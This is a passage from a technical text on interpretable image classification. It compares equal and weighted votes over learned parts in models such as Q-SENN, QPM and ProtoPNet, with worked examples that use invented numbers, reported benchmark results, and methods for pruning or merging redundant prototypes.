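Bailey and Jain (1978) proved in *A Note on Distance-Weighted k-Nearest Neighbor Rules* that with unlimited data, no weighted rule has a lower error rate than the plain count for the same $k$. As examples accumulate, all $k$ neighbours move so close to the new case that their classes are equally informative about it, so there is no reason to weight them differently. With limited data, the farther neighbours may come from a region where other classes are common, so giving them less weight can help. Macleod, Luk and Titterington confirmed this in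 1987 by solving a simple case exactly.

In the invented vote between three bird species, Dudani's rule gives A 2.28 points, B 1.12 and C none, with 1 minus the similarity as the distance. A wins, as it did in the count, but the weights are hard to interpret. The throat that matched A gets 0.56, but it would get only 0.15 if the poorly matching tail of C were not in the photograph, because its weight depends on the worst match on the list. This supports Wickstrøm and colleagues' complaint that such a factor is arbitrary. Other formulas avoid this dependence but still use similarities from a learned space. Elhadri and colleagues consider cosine similarity unreliable there and call for better measures.

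A more basic problem is that a common wing can match as closely as a rare beak. As with votes, the evidence that a similarity $s$ provides for species A over species B is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid A)}{P(s\mid B)}$$

The invented percentages below show how often a photograph of each species matches A's prototypes closely, fairly or poorly.

| Part and match | Photographs of A | Photographs of B | Evidence for A |
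|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, close | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Beak, close | 50% | 2% | 3.2 |
| Beak, fair | 40% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Beak, poor | 10% | 90% | −2.2 |

A close match of the wing is worth nothing because both species produce it equally often. A fair match of the beak is worth 1.6, half as much as a close one, so closeness matters for the beak, but only because the beak differs between the species.

For this pair of species, a designer could round these values to 0 points for the wing and 3, 2 or −2 for the beak. Each number would then have a meaning the reader could check against photographs of the two species, unlike a distance.

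## Fixing equal weights first and letting the features adapt

In the studies that Dawes summarised, researchers could change the weight of an exam score but not the score itself. A neural network's features are not fixed in this way, because a designer can retrain them. The designer can therefore make the weights equal first and then let training find features that work well with equal weights. At Leibniz University Hannover, Norrenbrock and colleagues have built a series of image classifiers on this plan, in three steps:

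1. Train an ordinary network, with an extra term in the loss that rewards features for responding to different places in the photograph.
2. Choose a small set of features, usually 50 out of 2,048, and decide which of them count for which class, with about five per class.
3. Freeze the final layer and retrain the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to the classes they count for.

The SLDD-Model, from 2022, freezes real-valued weights in the last step. Q-SENN and QPM freeze equal ones.

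### What a frozen weight does to a feature

Suppose every weight is 0 or 1, and let $S_j$ be the set of species that have feature $j$ on their lists. The network converts the species' scores into probabilities $p_c$ that add up to 1, and training reduces $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the species in the photograph. The derivative of this loss with respect to the activation $f_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial f_j}=\sum_{c\in S_j}p_c-[\,y\in S_j\,]$$

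where the bracket is 1 if species $y$ has the feature on its list and 0 if it does not. Training moves the activation in the opposite direction. If the photograph shows a species from $S_j$, the activation rises in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to species outside $S_j$. If it shows any other species, the activation falls in proportion to the probability given to species inside $S_j$. With 200 species, 50 features and five features per species, $S_j$ contains 20 species on average. Training therefore pushes each feature to respond to about 20 species and not to the other 180.

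Suppose instead that the feature has unequal weights, 2 for species A and 0.5 for species B, and that the network assigns zero probability to every other species. The derivative is then $-1.5\,p_B$ on a photograph of A and $1.5\,p_A$ on a photograph of B. Training raises the activation for A and lowers it for B, so the feature moves towards responding only to A. If both weights are 1, both derivatives are zero, so only other features are trained to separate A from B.

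Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, make the same argument in words. When all weights are the same size, a higher activation does not favour any one of the species that share the feature. They expected this to discourage class detectors, which respond to one whole species, and to produce features closer to a plain yes or no.

### From free weights to three values

Q-SENN starts with freely fitted weights $w_{cj}$ and rounds them. For $n$ classes it keeps the $5n$ weights that are largest in absolute value, which is 1,000 weights for the 200 species in CUB-200. The smallest absolute value among those it keeps is the threshold $\epsilon$, and their average absolute value is $\alpha$. The new weights are

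$$w^{Q}_{cj}=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } w_{cj}\ge\epsilon\\ -\alpha & \text{if } w_{cj}\le-\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the fitted weights are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.6, and the program keeps four of them. The threshold is then 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, so the weights become 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 and −0.6. The first and third weights, originally 0.9 and 0.4, are now equal.

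Towell and Shavlik also replaced weights with averages, but afterwards they refitted only the biases. Q-SENN retrains the rest of the network while keeping the rounded weights fixed. It then fits new free weights to the changed features, rounds them, and retrains again, for a total of four rounds. Fewer assignments change with each round. The repetition is meant to remove assignments that depended on incidental details in the training photographs, such as a species' usual scenery.

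Norrenbrock and colleagues also ran the procedure without making the weights equal in size. This is the closest available test of equal weighting itself in a model whose features can adapt. The table gives their results with a ResNet-50 backbone and 448 by 448 pixel photographs.

| | Equal size | Free weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CUB-200 | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy on Stanford Cars | 92.9% | 92.6% |
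| Accuracy on TravelingBirds | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Two-valued features, CUB-200 | 80.4% | 53.2% |
| Share of the score from the strongest feature, CUB-200 | 30.0% | 46.8% |
| Alignment with annotated attributes, CUB-200 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Equal weights did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs of birds and cars. The half-point gain on CUB-200 is weak evidence of an improvement, since Q-SENN's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across five runs. The 2.7-point loss on TravelingBirds is more substantial. Free weights may help there because the model can give a low weight to a feature that responds partly to the scenery, whereas with equal weights it must count the feature fully or drop it.

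The features changed much more than the accuracy did. A feature counts as two-valued if a clustering algorithm divides its activations on the training photographs into exactly two groups. Only 15% of the features in an ordinary ResNet-50 were two-valued, compared with 67% in a concept bottleneck model, which learns yes-or-no attributes from human annotations. Q-SENN reached 80.4% without such annotations.

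The strongest feature also became less dominant, supplying an average of 30% of the score in Q-SENN, compared with 46.8% with free weights. If a species had five features that contributed equally, each would supply 20%, although Q-SENN's species do not all have five features.

By contrast, average alignment fell with equal weights. For each feature, the researchers found the annotated attribute that raised its activation most, and divided this rise by the feature's mean activation. The fall suggests that equal weights made the features harder to name, but the measure may exaggerate it. The measure gives higher scores to features that respond to few species, and equal weights discourage such features. For example, a feature that is either on or off and matches an attribute perfectly scores 10 if a tenth of the photographs activate it, but only 5 if a fifth do.

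In the supplement, the researchers let the weights take more than three values by dividing the range of the remaining weights into equal intervals and replacing each weight with the average for its interval. Accuracy did not generally improve, except for a slight gain on TravelingBirds, and the features overlapped more within the photograph. With just four permitted values, the features were about as spread out as those of the SLDD-Model, whose weights can take any value.

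### Choosing the lists all at once

Because Q-SENN applies one threshold to all the weights, some species end up with more features than others, and each also needs a bias. Some features count against a species. QPM removes all three complications by choosing the features and the species' lists together. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $j$, and let $w_{cj}$ be 1 if the feature is on the list of species $c$. A solver looks for

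$$\max_{s,\,w}\;\sum_{c}\sum_{j}a_{cj}\,w_{cj}\,s_j\;-\;\sum_{j}\sum_{k}r_{jk}\,s_j s_k\;+\;\sum_{j}b_j s_j$$

subject to

$$\sum_j s_j=50,\qquad \sum_j w_{cj}s_j=5\ \text{ for every } c,\qquad \sum_j w_{cj}w_{c'j}s_j\le 4\ \text{ for every pair } c\ne c'$$

The number $a_{cj}$ is the correlation, over the training photographs, between feature $j$'s activation and membership of species $c$. The penalty $r_{jk}$ is high if features $j$ and $k$ correlate with the same species. The last term favours features that respond to a small area of the photograph. The constraints keep 50 features, give each species exactly five, and prevent any two species from having the same list.

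Suppose the solver must choose two features for a species from three whose correlations with it are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.40. Without a penalty, it would choose the first two, which total 0.98. If those two respond to much the same species and have a penalty of 0.1, the sum subtracts the penalty twice, once for each order of the pair, which lowers their total to 0.78. The solver then chooses the first and third, which have no penalty and total 0.90.

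For CUB-200 and ResNet-50, the problem has more than 400,000 yes-or-no variables. The researchers relaxed some of the constraints and added them back where a solution broke them, which usually gave an answer in under four hours. Running the solver on the unrelaxed problem for three days improved the objective by 0.5%, but the retrained models were 0.1 points less accurate. Correlations measured before retraining only roughly predict which lists will work best after it.

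The table compares the models on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. "Sparse layer only" is an ordinary network with a newly fitted final layer that has about five free weights per class. Its features were not retrained.

| Model | Weights | Features retrained | CUB-200 | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | free, 2,048 per class | – | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Sparse layer only | free | no | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
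| SLDD-Model | free | yes | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | −α, 0 or α | yes | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 0 or 1 | yes | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

Retraining matters far more than the kind of weight. The SLDD-Model beats the sparse layer by 6.5 points on CUB-200 and 14.7 on ImageNet, even though the sparse layer could use 809 features on CUB-200 and the SLDD-Model only 50. The three retrained models differ by only 0.6 points on CUB-200 and 1.6 on ImageNet. Doubling QPM's features per class to ten adds 0.6 points on CUB-200 and 0.3 on ImageNet.

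QPM also differs from the SLDD-Model in how it chooses features, in giving every species the same number of them and in having no negative weights, so its lead is not evidence that equal weights are better. The ablations suggest that these other differences produce the lead. Without the penalty on similar features and the preference for small areas, QPM's accuracy on CUB-200 falls from 85.1% to 84.6%, about the same as the SLDD-Model's. If the lists can vary in length and need only average five features, accuracy falls to 84.3%, even with a bias to compensate species with short lists. The features on short lists also become more specific to a single species. On Stanford Cars, lists of equal length improve accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

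With other backbones, the real-valued SLDD-Model is sometimes more accurate than QPM. On CUB-200, it reaches 83.2% against QPM's 83.0% with the smaller ResNet-34, and 85.3% against 85.0% with Swin-small, a vision transformer. With Inception-v3, QPM is more accurate, at 84.2% against 83.1%. Once the features can adapt, equal weights seem to barely reduce accuracy on these datasets, but they don't reliably improve it.

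The preference term $b_j$ also lets a designer correct a fault found through the explanations. For example, if a model's features respond to scenery, the designer can favour features that are active away from the edges of the photograph. This raised QPM's accuracy on uncropped TravelingBirds photographs from 64.7% to 68.9%, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary network. It lowered accuracy on uncropped CUB-200 photographs by half a percentage point.

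Giving up negative weights could be a disadvantage on other data. Norrenbrock and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every bird has a black beak except one species, whose beak can be any other colour. A single negative weight on a black-beak feature would describe that species, while QPM might have to assign the feature to every other species.

### Two cowbirds and a red eye

Bronzed and Shiny Cowbirds are both black, and the human annotations in CUB-200 describe them almost identically. A Bronzed Cowbird has red eyes. In one QPM, the two species share four features, and the Bronzed Cowbird's fifth responds to the red eye. The shared features cancel, so the difference between the scores is

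$$y_{\text{Bronzed}}-y_{\text{Shiny}}=f_{\text{red eye}}-f_{\text{other}}$$

where $f_{\text{other}}$ is the activation of the Shiny Cowbird's own fifth feature. The numbers below are invented.

| Feature | On the list of | Eye visible | Eye hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shared features, total | both | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Red eye | Bronzed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fifth feature of Shiny | Shiny | 0.3 | 0.3 |
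| **Score of Bronzed** | | **3.9** | **2.9** |
| **Score of Shiny** | | **3.3** | **3.1** |

A reader can predict from the lists alone that the model will confuse the two species when the eye is hidden. Norrenbrock and colleagues found this in test photographs of Bronzed Cowbirds. When the red eye wasn't visible, the model chose other black birds, such as the Shiny Cowbird. The American Crow is another likely mistake because it shares three of the Bronzed Cowbird's features.

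A QPM trained on ImageNet separates Rottweilers from Dobermans by the head alone. It correctly classifies 87% of the photographs of these two breeds, but it can mistake one for the other when something covers the head or the dog holds it at an awkward angle. The model assigns both breeds' head features to the black and tan coonhound, so it can confuse the coonhound with either breed when little but the head is visible.

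These explanations partly address a problem from the user studies, where checking the sum gave people no reason to doubt a wrong prediction. A reader who knows that only the eye separates two species can look at the eye. Whether people do so is unknown. Norrenbrock and colleagues wrote that measuring how interpretable Q-SENN is would require experiments with people.

Free weights can make it hard to see how two classes differ. On ImageNet, the SLDD-Model has 14 pairs of classes whose weights point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The difference between two such classes lies in their biases or the overall size of their weights, which a reader cannot point to in a photograph. Two QPM classes share at most four of their five features, so their similarity never exceeds 0.8.

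The label "red eye" is reliable only for this comparison. Between the two cowbirds, the feature's activation is higher by nearly four times its mean when annotators marked a red eye. Across all 200 species this link largely disappears, because the feature also responds to other things on other birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that QPM's features have one meaning among similar species and several meanings overall, though they offer only this example as evidence. The derivative above gives a reason to expect this, since training rewards a feature for responding to the species in $S_j$ whether or not they share anything visible.

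Pairs that differ in a single feature are also uncommon in QPM. On CUB-200 there are about 26 of them among 19,900 possible pairs.

### Where the importance goes

In QPM, part of the importance moves from the weights into the real-valued activations. Before retraining, QPM rescales each feature by subtracting its mean $\mu_j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$. These two numbers then stay fixed. If $h_j$ is the activation before rescaling and $L_c$ is the list for species $c$, the score is

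$$y_c=\sum_{j\in L_c}\frac{h_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}=\sum_{j\in L_c}\frac{1}{\sigma_j}\,h_j\;-\;\sum_{j\in L_c}\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

In terms of the original activations, each feature has a weight of $1/\sigma_j$ and each species has its own constant. The rescaling absorbs these weights and constants, so the final layer has only zeros and ones as weights and no bias.

The hidden weights tend to be larger for rare parts. The rare red crown and the common brown wing in the earlier example had standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.40. With equal weights on the rescaled features, finding the crown would raise the score by about 14 and finding the wing by 2.5, so the crown would count almost six times as much. QPM's features are less uneven, since each is on about 20 lists, and retraining can change the activations further.

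These hidden weights can express only general importance, not class-specific importance. The backbone can partly get around this restriction, even with only zeros and ones in the last layer, because it processes the whole bird before the program reads off any activation. It could therefore produce a stronger beak activation when the rest of the bird resembles a species that only the beak can identify.

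Rescaling also gives an absent feature a negative activation, so a missing part counts against a species. Readers of a QPM explanation have to add positive and negative decimals instead of counting.

A count would be a good approximation if each feature had one typical value when present and another when absent. To test this, Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted two bell curves to each feature's activations and measured how little the curves overlap. On a scale where 100% means no overlap, the average on CUB-200 was 96.0% for QPM and 74.4% for the ordinary network. Most of QPM's features thus have two fairly distinct levels, but the measure does not show whether the gap between those levels is the same size for every feature.

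Rounding each activation to present or absent would turn QPM into a checklist of five items per species. An image of a Bronzed Cowbird with all its parts visible would score five points for Bronzed Cowbird and four for Shiny Cowbird. If the eye were hidden, both species would score four, whereas the real-valued sums would still differ because of small differences between weak activations. Comparing a trained model's predictions before and after rounding would show how many of its decisions depend on these differences.

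### Ordering the features in each photograph

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) uses the differences between activations. It keeps the lists of equal length and the weights of 0 and 1, but it sets negative activations to zero, so absent features no longer count against a species. For each photograph, it also ranks the features on a species' list from highest to lowest activation. Every listed feature has a weight of 1, so this is also the order of their contributions. The explanation therefore shows which features mattered most in that photograph, although the model has no importance weights.

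The order forms a tree. Depth 1 contains all species that share the predicted species' strongest feature. Depth 2 contains those that also share its second-strongest feature, and so on until only the predicted species remains. One example uses a smaller model, with 30 features and three per species, and a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird whose eye is pale and hard to see. Two features common to black birds are clearly active, but the red-eye feature hardly responds. The model therefore stops at depth 2 and returns a set of black birds that includes the right species, instead of guessing one.

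The researchers use ten photographs per class to calibrate where the model stops, so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Following the tree produces sets of species that look alike, but the sets become large at high rates. On CUB-200, they contain 1.22 species on average at a rate of 88%, close to the 1.16 from a standard method that ignores the explanation. At 95%, they contain 9.05 species, compared with 2.41 for the standard method.

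The features are ordered by activation, which can differ from their importance to a specific class. In the cowbird photograph, the red eye comes last because it is hardly visible, yet it is the only feature that could have distinguished the two cowbird species. A reader who focuses on the top of the list will see why the bird is a black bird but miss what separates it from its closest relative. The tree helps by placing the two species side by side, just above the point where they branch apart.

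CHiQPM also makes such pairs more common. Before retraining, it finds pairs of species that the ordinary network treats as similar (about one partner per species) and requires the solver to produce at least as many pairs that share all but one feature. On CUB-200, this means at least 100 pairs, compared with about 26 for QPM.

Training gets harder as classes share more features, because the derivative is smaller for a shared feature. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird a probability of 0.60 for Bronzed, 0.39 for Shiny and 0.01 for everything else. The derivative has a magnitude of 0.40 for a feature that only the Bronzed Cowbird has, such as its red eye, and 0.01 for a feature that both cowbirds share. In a similar example based on typical activations from CUB-200, the researchers calculated that the larger derivative was about 4,000 times the smaller. Training then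 acts almost entirely on the red-eye feature, which may begin to respond to anything else that is typical of Bronzed Cowbirds.

They therefore added another term to the loss:

$$-\,\frac{\text{mean activation on the right species' list}-\text{mean activation off the list}}{\text{highest activation}}$$

It pushes all the features on the list up equally and all the others down. With it, alignment with human attributes rose from 3.0 to 3.8 and the share of active features fell from 39.9% to 22.3%, while accuracy stayed at 85.3%. An explanation with fewer active features is shorter, and the result shows that features can have equal weights without being hard to name.

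CHiQPM correctly classifies 91.9% of Stanford Cars photographs and 75.3% of ImageNet, the latter 0.8 points below the ordinary network. The researchers also retrained it for longer than QPM, which may account for some of the gain. Its features are almost perfectly two-valued, with an average separation of 99.9% on CUB-200, so rounding them to present or absent would probably change fewer predictions than in QPM. A version without the rescaling by mean and standard deviation reached only 83.9% on CUB-200, which suggests that the weights implicit in the rescaling improve accuracy.

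### Adapting a small network instead of the backbone

Retraining a whole backbone takes a lot of compute, and a designer may want to leave a large pretrained one as it is. DINO-QPM, which Zimmermann and colleagues use to compare two blackbirds, keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains only a small network between it and the equal weights. The program can compute the frozen tokens in advance, so one pass through the training photographs takes about 6 seconds, compared with 40 for QPM with a ResNet-50.

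The researchers built versions of the earlier models on the same backbone.

| Model on frozen DINOv2 | Weights | CUB-200 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the classification token | free, 768 per class | 87.9% | 91.7% |
| Small network, all features | free, 512 per class | 78.1% | 92.9% |
| SLDD version | free, about 5 per class | 84.6% | 92.9% |
| Q-SENN version | −α, 0 or α | 85.4% | 93.3% |
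| DINO-QPM | 0 or 1 | 88.3% | 94.0% |

The model with the most restricted weights is the most accurate on both datasets, and a version with four features per species instead of five is equally accurate. The model beats the SLDD version by 3.7 points on birds, but the two also choose their features by different methods. Another cause of its accuracy is a penalty on scattered activations. Both accuracy and the share of the activation that fell on the bird rose markedly as Zimmermann and colleagues strengthened this penalty during the final stage of training. That share is 95.0% for DINO-QPM and 42.6% for the linear probe.

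They also varied the number of layers in the small network. Extra layers raised accuracy on CUB-200 steeply when the weights were limited to 0 and 1, but made no measurable difference when all the features had free weights. A final layer that can only add up features needs those features to separate the species already, and the extra layers let the network learn such features. The extra layers therefore do what importance weights would otherwise have done, but the explanation does not show them.

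The small network can only use what the frozen backbone provides. With tokens from the original DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the same method was right on 37.1% of the bird photographs. With the medium-sized DINOv2 backbone it was right on 88.3%. The largest DINOv2 backbone tested gave a slightly lower 86.5%, perhaps because its patch tokens carry less information about the photograph as a whole.

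## Redundant parts and how to remove them

When every part has the same weight, a designer can reduce the influence of an unhelpful part only by removing it, so choosing the parts has to replace adjusting their weights. In QPM, the network's features can still adapt to the chosen parts afterwards, but in keypoint counting the backbone is frozen, so the choice of parts is nearly all the designer can adjust.

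A part can be redundant in two ways. A shared part matches many classes about equally well, like a brown wing found in forty species, so it does little to distinguish them. Wickstrøm and colleagues use "redundant" for keypoints of this kind. A duplicate part repeats the evidence of another part of the same class, like a second patch of the same red crown. The duplicate can be excellent evidence, but the program has already counted it. Methods that find one kind of redundant part often miss the other.

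### What redundant parts do to a vote

Suppose two species are in contention and three parts vote independently, each with a reliability of 80%. The majority is right if all three parts are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896$$

Now add two shared parts that vote at random. The right species needs three of the five votes. It has them already if all three good parts are right. If two are right, it needs at least one of the random votes, which has a probability of 0.75. If only one is right, it needs both, which has a probability of 0.25. The majority is therefore right with probability

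$$0.512+0.384\times0.75+0.096\times0.25=0.824$$

The two shared parts cost 7.2 percentage points, although neither favours the wrong species.

Suppose the program splits the crown, one of the three good parts in the earlier example, into three duplicate patches that always agree. The crown then has three of the five votes and decides every case, so accuracy falls to 80%, the reliability of the crown alone. Even one extra copy lowers accuracy to 84.8% if the program breaks ties at random.

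Duplicates also make the count a misleading measure of confidence. The table shows how likely the majority is to be right after each result.

| Vote | Five independent parts | Crown votes three times |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 4–1 | 98.5% | 80.0% |
| 3–2 | 80.0% | 20.0% |

In the last row, the crown has more votes than the two independent parts that both conflict with it, and the species with more votes is probably the wrong one.

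Shared parts do less harm when many species are in contention. If the good parts' errors all go to one look-alike and the two random votes are spread evenly over forty species, the random votes rarely fall on the correct species or the look-alike, and accuracy is 88.4% instead of 82.4%. However, keypoint counting compares a photograph only with its closest prototypes, which may come from just a few species. Duplicates do the same harm however many species there are, because the copies always vote the same way.

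Removing a part is the same as giving it a weight of 0. The explanation is still a count, because every remaining part has a weight of 1. In these two examples, no other weighting does better than removal. A part that votes at random has a log-odds weight of 0, and for three parts that always agree, weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the same total as giving each a weight of a third. In both examples, removal returns accuracy to 89.6%.

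Removing a part is cruder than weighting it when the part is weak but still informative. Adding two more independent parts would improve the original vote only if each were right more than two thirds of the time. Adding two that are each right 60% of the time lowers accuracy to 86.9%. Log-odds weights could still get a little information from such parts, but a plain count is more accurate without them.

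### Dropping keypoints that several species share

Wickstrøm and colleagues suggested removing shared keypoints but did not try it. Engineers who matched photographs before the rise of neural networks had a similar problem, and their solutions could be adapted.

One is the ratio test, which the computer scientist David Lowe described in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004). For each keypoint in a new image, the program finds the distance $d_1$ to its closest match and the distance $d_2$ to the closest match that belongs to a different object. It keeps the match only if

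$$\frac{d_1}{d_2}<0.8$$

If another object fits almost as well, the match is weak evidence of which object is in the picture. Lowe reported that rejecting such matches removed 90% of false matches and fewer than 5% of correct ones.

For keypoint counting, "a different object" would become "a different species". As an illustration, the table below adds an invented second-best similarity to each of the six matches from the invented vote between species A, B and C. A cosine similarity $s$ corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2-2s}$ between unit vectors.

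| Keypoint | Vote | Similarity | Best similarity in another species | Ratio of distances | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | A | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.55 | yes |
| Crown | A | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.76 | yes |
| Throat | A | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.98 | no |
| Breast | B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.96 | no |
| Wing | B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.97 | no |
| Tail | C | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.97 | no |

After the ratio test, A has two votes and the others have none. The near-tie over the throat, which decided the plain count, no longer affects the answer. In some photographs no match would pass the test, and the program would have to decline to answer or return to the full count.

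The ratio test uses only the nearest competitor, so a part that two species share fails just as surely as one that a hundred share, even if it would rule out the other 198 species. Methods borrowed from text search account for how many species share a part. In *Video Google*, Sivic and Zisserman (2003) searched films for objects. They grouped similar image patches into clusters, called visual words, and treated each frame as a text made of these words. Chen and colleagues describe such models as related to ProtoPNet because both compare an image with a learned set of patches.

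Search engines have long ignored words like "the", and Sivic and Zisserman likewise put the most common visual words on a stop list. They weighted the remaining words by inverse document frequency. With species in place of documents, the weight of part $j$ would be

$$\log\frac{N}{n_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of species and $n_j$ is how many of them have the part. Among 200 species, a beak found in only one gets 5.3, a brown wing found in forty gets 1.6, and a part that every species has gets 0. These are importance weights, though general and not class-specific, so using them would turn the count into a weighted sum. A stop list needs only a cut-off. If the limit is twenty species, the beak counts as one and the wing as nothing.

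A designer could build such a list for keypoint counting from the labelled photographs it already uses. For each of the 16,000 prototype keypoints on CUB-200, the program would count once how many other species have a keypoint above some similarity. But choosing the similarity and the cut-off would require more labelled photographs, so the method would lose some of its freedom from training. SLIC's uneven segments could also make a common wing look rare.

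The shared keypoints should also stay in the pool during matching. If the designer deleted every brown wing beforehand, a brown wing in a new photograph would be matched to some other keypoint, perhaps a brown breast, and might count towards the species that breast belongs to. It is safer to keep the brown wings in the pool and leave their matches out of the count.

### Pruning prototypes by their nearest patches

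ProtoPNet's pruning rule is instead meant to remove prototypes that show background. The program finds the training patches closest to each prototype and checks which classes they come from. If too few come from the prototype's own class, the program deletes the prototype. Suppose it checks six patches and requires five from the right class. A sparrow prototype that really shows a branch will fail, because many species sit on branches and the closest patches will come from many of them.

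Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues (2021), in *ProtoMIL*, adapted the rule to microscope images of tissue, which are so large that the program first cuts them into thousands of patches. They also used six neighbours, but had the program set how many must come from the right class. It used the number that reduced accuracy on the training images least while leaving every class at least one prototype. Pruning removed about 30% of the prototypes on average across five datasets.

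The ProtoMIL paper describes the loss in performance from pruning as usually not noticeable. Accuracy rose by half a point on one dataset but fell on the other four, by as much as 3.7 points. The reported drop for kidney tumours, from 94.66% to 91.5%, is probably too large. The main comparison lists 94.66% as a competing model's score and 92.79% as ProtoMIL's, so pruning seems to have lowered accuracy there by 1.3 points. Each drop is small compared with the variation between runs, but drops on four of five datasets are some evidence that pruning reduces accuracy.

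Later tests found that pruning does little for ProtoPNet. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), pruning removed only a few prototypes, made the model slightly easier to interpret and did not reliably delete prototypes that showed background. *ProtoMask* (2025) compared how many prototypes several models still used after training, and only PIP-Net had reduced the number on every dataset. The other models also had a penalty on absolute weights, but it did not take any prototype out of use. This is unsurprising for ProtoPNet, because its penalty does not apply to the weights between prototypes and their own class.

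Deleting parts after training also works better with free weights than with equal ones, because the remaining weights can adjust. When Donnelly and colleagues deleted the prototypes that users had asked them to remove, about 81 per model, validation accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Retraining reduced the drop to 0.6 points. In their skin-lesion model, they cut the prototypes from 21 to 12 by choosing new weights from the set of last layers that performed almost equally well, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%.

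A count has no weights to adjust, and deleting parts can leave some species with longer lists than others. The designer can avoid this by ranking each species' parts and keeping the same number for every species. The ranking could use importance weights that don't appear in the explanation. In *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020) learn an importance weight for each prototype, which is a whole image, and can use the weights to prune uninformative prototypes. But ranking alone may not be enough, since ProtoQuant needed further training to stay accurate with only its ten highest-weighted prototypes per species.

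### Merging instead of deleting

In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) found that around 30% of the prototypes removed by ProtoPNet's rule showed meaningful parts rather than background. The rule cannot separate the two because a pale belly found in seventeen species has neighbours from many classes, just as a branch in the background does.

Their remedy is to let several classes use the same prototype:

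1. Train a ProtoPNet as usual, with ten prototypes per class.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of prototypes is.
3. For the most similar pairs, delete one prototype and connect its class to the other. Add the deleted prototype's weights to those of the survivor.
4. Refit the last layer and repeat from step 2.

The distance between two prototypes' vectors is a poor guide in step 2. ProtoPNet's training includes a separation cost, which pushes the patches of each image away from the prototypes of other classes. Two sparrows' eyes can therefore end up far apart even though they look alike. Rymarczyk and colleagues compare activations instead. If $g(x,p)$ is the activation of prototype $p$ on training image $x$, the similarity of $p$ and $\tilde p$ is

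$$\frac{1}{\sum_x\big(g(x,p)-g(x,\tilde p)\big)^2}$$

Two prototypes are similar if they activate about equally on every image, even if their vectors are far apart. The researchers showed 57 people pairs of prototypes chosen by similar activation and pairs chosen by the distance between their vectors, and asked which pair was more consistent. Of 285 answers, 195 favoured the pairs chosen by activation, 61 favoured those chosen by distance, and 29 were undecided.

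The table compares merging with two ways of training a small model from the start, on CUB-200.

| Backbone | Prototypes | Merged from 2,000 | ProtoPNet with this number | Shared by all classes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% | 72.6% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 73.6% | 71.5% | 69.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 74.7% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 600 | 76.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

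The two small models with DenseNet-121 probably trained badly. In the other rows, merging beats an equally small ProtoPNet by about 2 to 6 points. Merging pairs at random also worked surprisingly well until about half the prototypes were gone, so many of the original 2,000 must have been expendable.

For a classifier with equal weights, merging has an advantage over deletion. A merged part is on both species' lists, so it cancels when the reader compares their scores. If the two shared parts in the voting example cancelled instead of voting at random, accuracy would return to 89.6% without removing either part. Both parts would still count against a third species that lacked them.

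However, adding the weights in step 3 can make a class count the same part twice. In one example, eighteen prototypes from seventeen classes became a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings, so at least one class had two of the eighteen. If every weight had been 1, that class would now have a weight of 2 for its belly. Resetting it to 1 would restore equal weighting and remove the duplicate.

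Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove that merging leaves some predictions unchanged, and their proof assumes equal weights, with 1 between each prototype and its own class and 0 elsewhere. If the merged prototypes are close enough, each merger changes a class's score by at most

$$\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how close they must be. This is never more than 0.82. If merging replaces two prototypes in every class, a lead of 3.3 points is enough to guarantee the same prediction. The red-bellied woodpecker in ProtoPNet's table of points led the red-cockaded woodpecker by nearly 16.

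### Finding duplicates

The nearest-patch rule cannot detect duplicates. If two prototypes show the same sparrow's head, the nearest patches to both come from the right species, so the rule keeps both prototypes.

In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) looked for redundant prototypes in a ProtoPNet trained on birds. The model had ten prototypes for each of 200 species, which gives 45 pairs per species and 9,000 in total. In 63 pairs the two prototypes were identical, which can happen when both are replaced by the same training patch. In another 93 pairs the two prototypes were so close that they looked alike.

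The researchers then changed the colour, contrast, saturation, shape and texture of images and measured how much each prototype's similarity score fell. In most of the 93 pairs, both prototypes were sensitive to the same changes and were probably redundant. In a few pairs, they were sensitive to different changes. Two patches that look the same to a person can therefore supply different evidence, one from colour and the other from shape, and deleting either would lose information.

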